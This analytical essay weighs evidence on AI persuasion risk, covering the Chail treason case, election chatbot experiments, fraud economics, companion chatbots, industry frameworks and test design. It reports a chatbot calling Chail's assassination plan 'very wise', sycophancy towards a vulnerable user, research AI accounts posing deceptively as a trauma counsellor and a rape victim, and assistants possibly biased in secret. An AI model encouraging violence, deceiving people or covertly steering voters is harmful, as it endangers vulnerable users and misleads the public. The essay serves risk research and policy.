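The chatbot's messages both encouraged and discouraged Chail. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied "that's very wise" and said it thought he could do it, according to the prosecution's account reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. But when he said that he would probably die, it told him that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it wrote that it would never let him die, but it also agreed that they would be united in death.

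Two psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic, but both thought the chatbot might have encouraged him. One considered him particularly vulnerable because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. Chail told police that he gave up when he remembered the chatbot's message that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this. *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* (Lee, BBC, 2023) mentions only that the chatbot encouraged his plans. It is plausible that the chatbot influenced him in both ways, but nobody can know whether he would have gone to Windsor, or given up, without it.

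### Encouragement, practical help and mere presence

The worry in Chail's case is that AI encouraged him, but other attackers have used it to get information. In January 2025, a soldier shot himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT's responses contained information already available on the internet and warnings against illegal activity. According to a federal criminal complaint, the person who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May also used an AI chat program to research explosives.

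We can learn little about persuasion from these two cases, because both men seem to have decided what to do before they looked for the information. The important question is whether AI gave them anything they couldn't easily have found elsewhere. Even an unpersuasive assistant could be dangerous if it makes an attack easier.

Some attackers will have used a chatbot that had no influence on them, and this will often be the case. About a fifth of Americans used ChatGPT weekly in August 2025, so about the same share of attackers would probably have done so even if it influenced none of them. To judge whether a chatbot contributed to an attack, investigators therefore need to know what it wrote and when the plan began. The Connecticut killing that led to a lawsuit against OpenAI raises similar questions, although the alleged motive was a paranoid delusion rather than a political cause.

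### Two views of the danger

One view is that changes in opinion are a poor guide to violence. In support, only a small proportion of radicals act, and conspiracy chats had a weak effect on what people would post. *The ABC Model* (McCauley, 2020) even suggests that giving up on changing radicals' opinions may make it easier to stop them from acting. If this view is right, persuasive chatbots are less dangerous than their effects on survey answers suggest, but chatbots that debunk extremist claims would also prevent fewer attacks than their makers might hope.

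Opinion could still affect political violence indirectly. McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, call for more research on how people's sense of public opinion encourages or discourages such violence. An AI that made thousands of people slightly more tolerant of attacks might never persuade any of them to attack, but the shift in opinion could convince one person that the community would approve of an attack.

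The other view is that the danger is mobilisation, in which an AI moves people who already sympathise with a violent cause to act by talking with them privately and at length. The petition study supports part of this, because the chats changed behaviour mostly among existing supporters. Wolfowicz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between contact with extremists online and radical behaviour, though violent people may seek out such contacts. Secrecy could add to the danger. Chail wrote that he had lied to almost everyone except Sarai, so friends and relatives had little chance to talk him out of his plan.

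But the petition study is weak evidence about violence, since signing takes far less encouragement than joining an armed group. A chatbot also lacks much of what draws people into such groups. McCauley and Moskalenko review research which found that the great majority of foreign fighters who went to Iraq travelled in small groups. An AI can't travel with anyone or share the risk, but it may be able to offer affection. Chail told a psychiatrist that being united with Sarai after death was quite a big motive. This is one case, of a man who was losing touch with reality, but it suggests that attachment to a chatbot could sometimes motivate someone as loyalty to friends does in a group.

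The two views are compatible. If personal ties, emotion and opportunity largely determine who acts, opinion surveys will miss most of the danger, and a chatbot that affects any of these could matter even if it changes nobody's mind. The disagreement is mainly about how many sympathisers are close to violence and whether talking to an AI brings them closer.

Comparing sympathisers who acted with those who didn't would help. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a study by Jamie Bartlett, Jonathan Birdwell and Michael King that compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 nonviolent radicals. The nonviolent radicals were more likely to have jobs, to have gone to university and to have taken part in political protest. Researchers with access to chat records could check whether people who became violent had received more encouragement or practical help from an AI than those who didn't. They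 would have to allow for the possibility that people who had already decided to act asked for more encouragement and help.

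## What should threat models of AI manipulation assume?

A threat model describes who might cause harm, to whom and how, and what they would need to succeed. AI manipulation needs several threat models because no single measure of persuasiveness captures the danger. For example, a chatbot that could never persuade anyone to carry out an attack might still change the result of a close election or persuade a pensioner to hand over their savings.

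A rough estimate of the harm multiplies four quantities:

extra acts = N × r × Δ × (1 − s)

N is the number of people someone tries to influence, and r is the share of them who engage with the AI. Δ is how much the AI raises each person's chance of acting, which depends on the base rate and on how often the person talks to the AI. s is the share of acts that somebody else prevents, as when a bank blocks a payment. The petition and donation experiments measured Δ for small acts. We can't estimate r or s from them, because the researchers paid everyone to take part and nobody was trying to stop people from signing.

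### Elections

Each person has little at stake in their own vote, so the experiments are more informative about elections than about most other threats. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans chat with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

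In the American chats, the AI moved people 2 to 3 points towards its candidate on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that shift remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris AI (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). The AI didn't need to hide its aim, because participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

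Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day, but did not check how they actually voted. In the United States, support for a candidate was 2 to 3 percentage points higher among people whose chatbot had backed that candidate than among those whose chatbot had backed the opponent. The gap was 8 to 10 points in Canada and 6 to 9 in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots backing opposing candidates, so talking to one chatbot would probably have about half that effect compared with having no conversation.

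Telling the AI to avoid facts reduced its effect on stated votes for the Canadian Conservative Pierre Poilievre by about 7 points, but made no clear difference for his Liberal opponent, Mark Carney. In the petition study, facts were the least effective way to get signatures. Signing a petition may depend less on a person's opinion, and more on being asked, than choosing a candidate does.

### The price of a persuaded voter

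Campaigns also have to get voters to listen, and *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of doing so. The paper reports two experiments, with more than 10,000 people in total, in which a Claude chatbot changed opinions about as much as a video of a human advocate or a real campaign ad. In the first, the chatbot and the video each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. The increase was about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and 5 points about a month later.

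The researchers then bought Facebook and Instagram ads that invited people to talk to the chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, which cost another 5 cents each in computing. That comes to $3.68 per conversation. If each conversation has the lasting 5-point effect, persuading one person takes 20 conversations and costs about $74. Paying people $1 to chat reduced the cost per person persuaded to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific reduced it to $48.

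Chen and colleagues estimate that ordinary campaigning costs $100 per persuaded voter, meaning only someone who changed their view of one policy. This figure depends heavily on one assumption. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest, which gives an effect of 0.05 points at 5 cents a view. The median would give an effect of 0.7 points and a cost of about $7 per persuaded voter. For the chatbot, they assumed that the full effect would remain. Their comparison therefore favors AI, and it doesn't show that chatbots are the cheaper way to win votes.

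The chatbot is limited more by reach than by price. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000, even with the pessimistic 1% assumption.

### Chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns tried persuasive chatbots on real voters in 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* explains that a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over if the voter replies.

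*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports, citing CBS News, that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted responded to its chatbot. Between 10% and 20% of those who responded stayed engaged for an hour or more. Other attempts to start conversations had similar response rates.

| Attempt | People or messages | Conversations or replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign described by Tadepalli | Not given | Not given | 1.7% |
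| Wisconsin Supreme Court race | 1.1 million people | Over 10,000 | About 0.9% |
| Texting firm Vector Political | 2.5 million messages | 20,000 to 30,000 | About 1% |
| Chen and colleagues' ad offering $1 | 8,253 people | 73 with at least two replies | About 0.9% |

The Wisconsin figures come from Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Vector Political's figures come from NPR, which also quotes the firm as saying that 5% to 10% of people respond. That rate is hard to reconcile with the firm's own totals, unless it sends several messages to each person or doesn't count a short reply as a conversation. The firm says 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. An hour of engagement may include much less than an hour of texting, since people often leave long gaps between texts.

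If a campaign targets a million voters at the rates in Tadepalli's example, 17,000 reply and 1,700 to 3,400 stay engaged. If the chatbot raises support among those who stay by 5 points, the lasting effect that Chen and colleagues measured, the campaign gains 85 to 170 supporters. Even if it had the same effect on everyone who replied, the campaign would gain only 850. An ad with a hundredth of the effect, 0.05 points, would gain 500 if all million voters saw it.

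The danger from campaign chatbots therefore depends mainly on reach. Making the chatbot twice as persuasive would add at most 170 supporters per million voters among those who stay engaged. A few hundred votes can still matter, since 537 votes decided Florida and the presidency in 2000. But in Wisconsin, a 5-point effect on 10,000 people would have added only about 500 votes for a candidate who won by a large margin anyway.

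Laws that require campaigns to disclose their chatbots could make people less likely to reply, though the evidence is mixed. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 3,600 people in the United States and Britain about campaign contact from either a person or an AI. People considered contact from an AI less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom, and they thought less of the organisation behind it. Willingness to take part was the only one of the six outcomes that was not clearly worse for AI contact.

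### Is AI persuasion weak outside experiments?

Tadepalli argues that success in experiments has not translated into real influence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads for the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side, yet Republicans did badly and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also points to covert influence operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five in OpenAI's first report on them got above the second level of a six-level scale of how far such operations spread.

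The midterm results are only weak evidence that the chatbots failed to persuade the few people who talked to them. Most of the money paid for videos, such as one of Republican senator John Cornyn dancing with a Democratic candidate (Deseret News, 2026). AI makes such videos cheaper to produce, but viewers can't have a conversation with them. An extra 85 to 170 supporters per million targeted voters would also be too few for any poll to detect.

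The low response rates are better evidence for Tadepalli's view. They also support Simon's view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that the hard part is getting people's attention, not persuading them.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) agrees that AI has little impact today. He places its overall persuasive ability between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's, because he gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. But he suspects that experiments understate what models can do, partly because ethical rules stop researchers from letting the models lie freely.

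His main example is an experiment that researchers in Zurich ran on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, without telling its users. The AI accounts posed as people such as a trauma counsellor and a rape victim, and ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds. GPT-4o had reached about the 78th in OpenAI's own tests on similar arguments. The comparison is suggestive, but OpenAI had paid people to rate the arguments, while the Zurich team counted how often users said they had changed their minds, so the difference may come from the measure. The forum also attracts people who are willing to change their views.

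AI can have little impact in practice and still be able to influence people more than studies have shown. Threat models for the next election can reasonably assume that unsolicited chatbots will reach few people, but they shouldn't assume that the effects measured so far are the largest possible.

### When people start the conversation

A campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot, but ChatGPT already had about 800 million weekly users in 2025. Some of them ask how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt from winning a mayoral race and asked Claude for advice. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate. This isn't evidence of manipulation, but it shows that whoever decides how an assistant responds can reach voters without having to find them.

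If 70 million Americans used ChatGPT in a given week and 1% of them discussed their vote with it, that would be about 700,000 conversations. To have as many long conversations by text, a campaign with the response rates above would have to contact 200 to 400 million people. This overstates the difference because many of the ChatGPT conversations would be short, but not by enough to remove it.

An election threat model should therefore distinguish between a campaign that sends texts and a developer that secretly instructs its assistant to favour a candidate. In a middle case, outsiders influence the assistant's answers through the material it draws on. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised campaigns to make their candidates' positions clearer online, because chatbots cite party platforms, campaign websites and YouTube interviews.

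Outsiders can test a widely used assistant by asking it the same question thousands of times, so a crude bias is risky for the developer, though a subtle one would be harder to find. In the lottery study, the model gave everything to charity when researchers questioned it directly but suggested much smaller sums in conversation. Testers would therefore have to examine realistic conversations as well as direct questions.

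### Fraud

AI could increase fraud without being any more persuasive than a person, because criminals could afford to keep talking to people who seem unlikely to pay. Suppose a fraudster spends $100 on labour to befriend someone for a month, and each victim loses $50,000. The scheme breaks even if one target in 500 pays. Chen and colleagues spent 5 cents per conversation on computing. At that rate, a hundred conversations would cost $5, and the scheme would break even if one target in 10,000 paid.

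Those savings are not certain. The romance-scam insiders said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI, and criminals also have to pay for phone numbers, fake accounts and ways to move the money. But in a threat model for fraud, a low average effect and the speed at which effects fade are weak reasons to assume the risk is low.

Checks outside the conversation probably determine how much harm a scam chatbot can do. Almost every victim has to make a payment, and a bank can delay a large transfer to a new account whatever the customer believes. If banks stop half of these payments, they halve the losses, even if the chatbot is very persuasive. Asking customers whether they trust the recipient is a much weaker check, because the scam works by building that trust. Researchers who study only the conversation will miss the effect of these checks.

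### Long relationships with vulnerable users

A chatbot can influence someone who talks to it every day without anyone intending harm. It may agree too readily, as ChatGPT did with Allan Brooks, or its developer may reward whatever keeps people talking. Because users come back on their own, repeated conversations with the same person matter more than the number of people reached.

How effects add up is uncertain. Suppose that about 40% of a conversation's effect remains after a month, as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, and that it shrinks by the same proportion every day. Each day it keeps about 97% of its strength. If every daily chat adds the same push, the total after 30 days, measured in single chats, is

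1 + 0.97 + 0.97² + … + 0.97²⁹ ≈ 20

In the threshold model, a push twenty times as large as the petition push would make almost anyone do almost anything. People who use chatbots daily don't behave like that, so later conversations must add much less than the first. But even if each later conversation adds only a tenth as much, the total after a month is more than twice the effect of one conversation. An experiment with a single conversation can't measure how much later ones add.

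Threat models should also account for how many users are already close to a breakdown or a suicide attempt, because a small push is enough to trigger either. A threat model for companion chatbots should therefore assume months of use by people in distress. It should not assume that a friend or doctor will notice, because some heavy users have no other support.

### A few people with special access

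Some people can do great damage with one decision because they hold senior office, control large sums or have access to important systems. Someone trying to influence them would need to reach only a handful, and could spend far more effort on each than a campaign spends on a voter. We can learn little about this threat from an average effect across thousands of survey participants, because the threat depends on how the most receptive person responds.

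Suppose any one of 20 people can authorise a dangerous act, and an AI has a 1% chance of persuading each of them. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If two people must agree, the chance falls to about 1.7%, assuming they decide independently. If both rely on the same AI for advice, the second approval offers much less protection.

Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that a capable AI might not have to deceive anyone, because the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that really is in their interests and show them true evidence for it. His example is Lyndon Johnson, who gained power as Democratic leader in the US Senate by treating all 203 committee seats as possible trades. Johnson found out what each senator wanted and arranged exchanges that left many of them better off and in his debt. An AI could look for such deals among far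 more people. Each deal might be good for the person who accepts it, but together the deals could give the AI, or whoever controls it, too much power.

The argument is plausible for favours and appointments. It is weaker for acts that would make someone lose their career or freedom, because an honest persuader would need to offer enough to make up for the loss. An AI that nobody trusts with money or authority also has less to offer. Still, Binder identifies a gap in any defence that only looks for lies. Limits on what a person may do alone work whether or not the persuader is honest.

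### Where companies and the EU draw the line

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A model meets the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale, so changing opinions in a survey would not be enough.

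The 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk, and its highest level for that risk was a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. That approach suits cases where misuse is visible, such as a network of fake accounts, but it doesn't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to hold back a model.

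The old system also had problems. Chen and colleagues point out that OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk mainly because people judged its messages persuasive, even though such judgments seldom predict how much a message changes minds.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that distort behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if they seriously weaken people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The developer doesn't have to intend these effects. The article separately bans exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. Because it requires significant harm, Article 5 fits fraud and some harmful companion chatbots better than election campaigns, where the harm to each voter is tiny.

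The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers more of the other threats. It calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Honest deals like those Binder describes would probably fall outside Article 5, because they don't weaken anyone's ability to decide.

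American state laws mostly concern disclosure. Deseret News counts 29 states that ban political deepfakes or require a label, but notes that these laws don't affect how chatbots describe candidates. NPR reports that North Dakota and California require campaigns to say in the first message that the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. Lin and colleagues' participants knew they were talking to a persuasive AI, and it still influenced them.

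### Can a petition test show that a model has crossed the line?

A petition or bonus test can show that one model is better than another, or than a leaflet, at getting people to do something easy. A large jump between models would give a developer good reason to investigate further. But neither DeepMind's threshold nor Article 5 is about easy, harmless acts, so no score can show that a model has crossed either line.

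A low score doesn't prove that a model is safe either. The health chatbot in DeepMind's own study may have scored low because safety training had made it dull, and removing that training might change the result. The tests also last only minutes, so they can't measure the effect of repeated conversations, which matters for AI companions, and they don't measure whether a bank or a colleague would step in.

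Proving that a chatbot caused a particular decision is harder still. If a chat raises petition signing from 30% to 50% and deters nobody from signing, it is responsible for 20 of every 50 signatures, or 40%, but nobody can tell which ones. The share can be higher for rare acts. If the same push raises the rate of an act from 1% to 2.3%, it is responsible for 13 of every 23 cases, or 57%. A small absolute effect can therefore mean that the AI probably caused the act in any given case.

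### Better tests that would be ethical

Researchers can study demanding acts without harming anyone if the acts are good for people. An AI could encourage participants to have a recommended colonoscopy, give up smoking or increase their pension contributions, and the researchers could check medical or payroll records. If the strategies that get the most signatures also produce the most screenings, petition tests would be more useful as a warning. If they don't, developers should stop relying on petition tests.

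A second design would keep the cause and the chatbot the same and randomly vary the request. Some people would be asked to sign a petition, and others to give £20 of their own money or volunteer for a full day. This would directly measure how influence changes as the request becomes more demanding. The study wouldn't need to be very large. If 5% of people would volunteer anyway and the chat had the same odds ratio as in the petition example, 2.33, about 320 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For an act with a base rate of 1%, each group would need about 1,500 people.

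Tests for fraud and special access could use people who agree in advance to be tested at an unannounced time in the next few months. Employees could consent to an AI trying to talk them into breaking a harmless rule made up for the test. The organisation could then see whether they asked a colleague and whether its controls worked. Knowing that a test is coming would make people more careful, so the results would probably understate the danger.

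Some developers run tests without human participants. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test in which one AI tries to change the opinion of another, OpenAI's o4-mini, which plays a voter. Nearly all the models succeeded more than half the time. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republican campaigns have used simulated voters to predict how people will respond to ads. Such simulations cost little to run and harm nobody, so they may help researchers choose which strategies to test on people. But a simulated voter has no savings to lose and can't ignore a text message. Until somebody compares its choices with those of people who face real consequences, its answers can't show whether a model is dangerous or safe.
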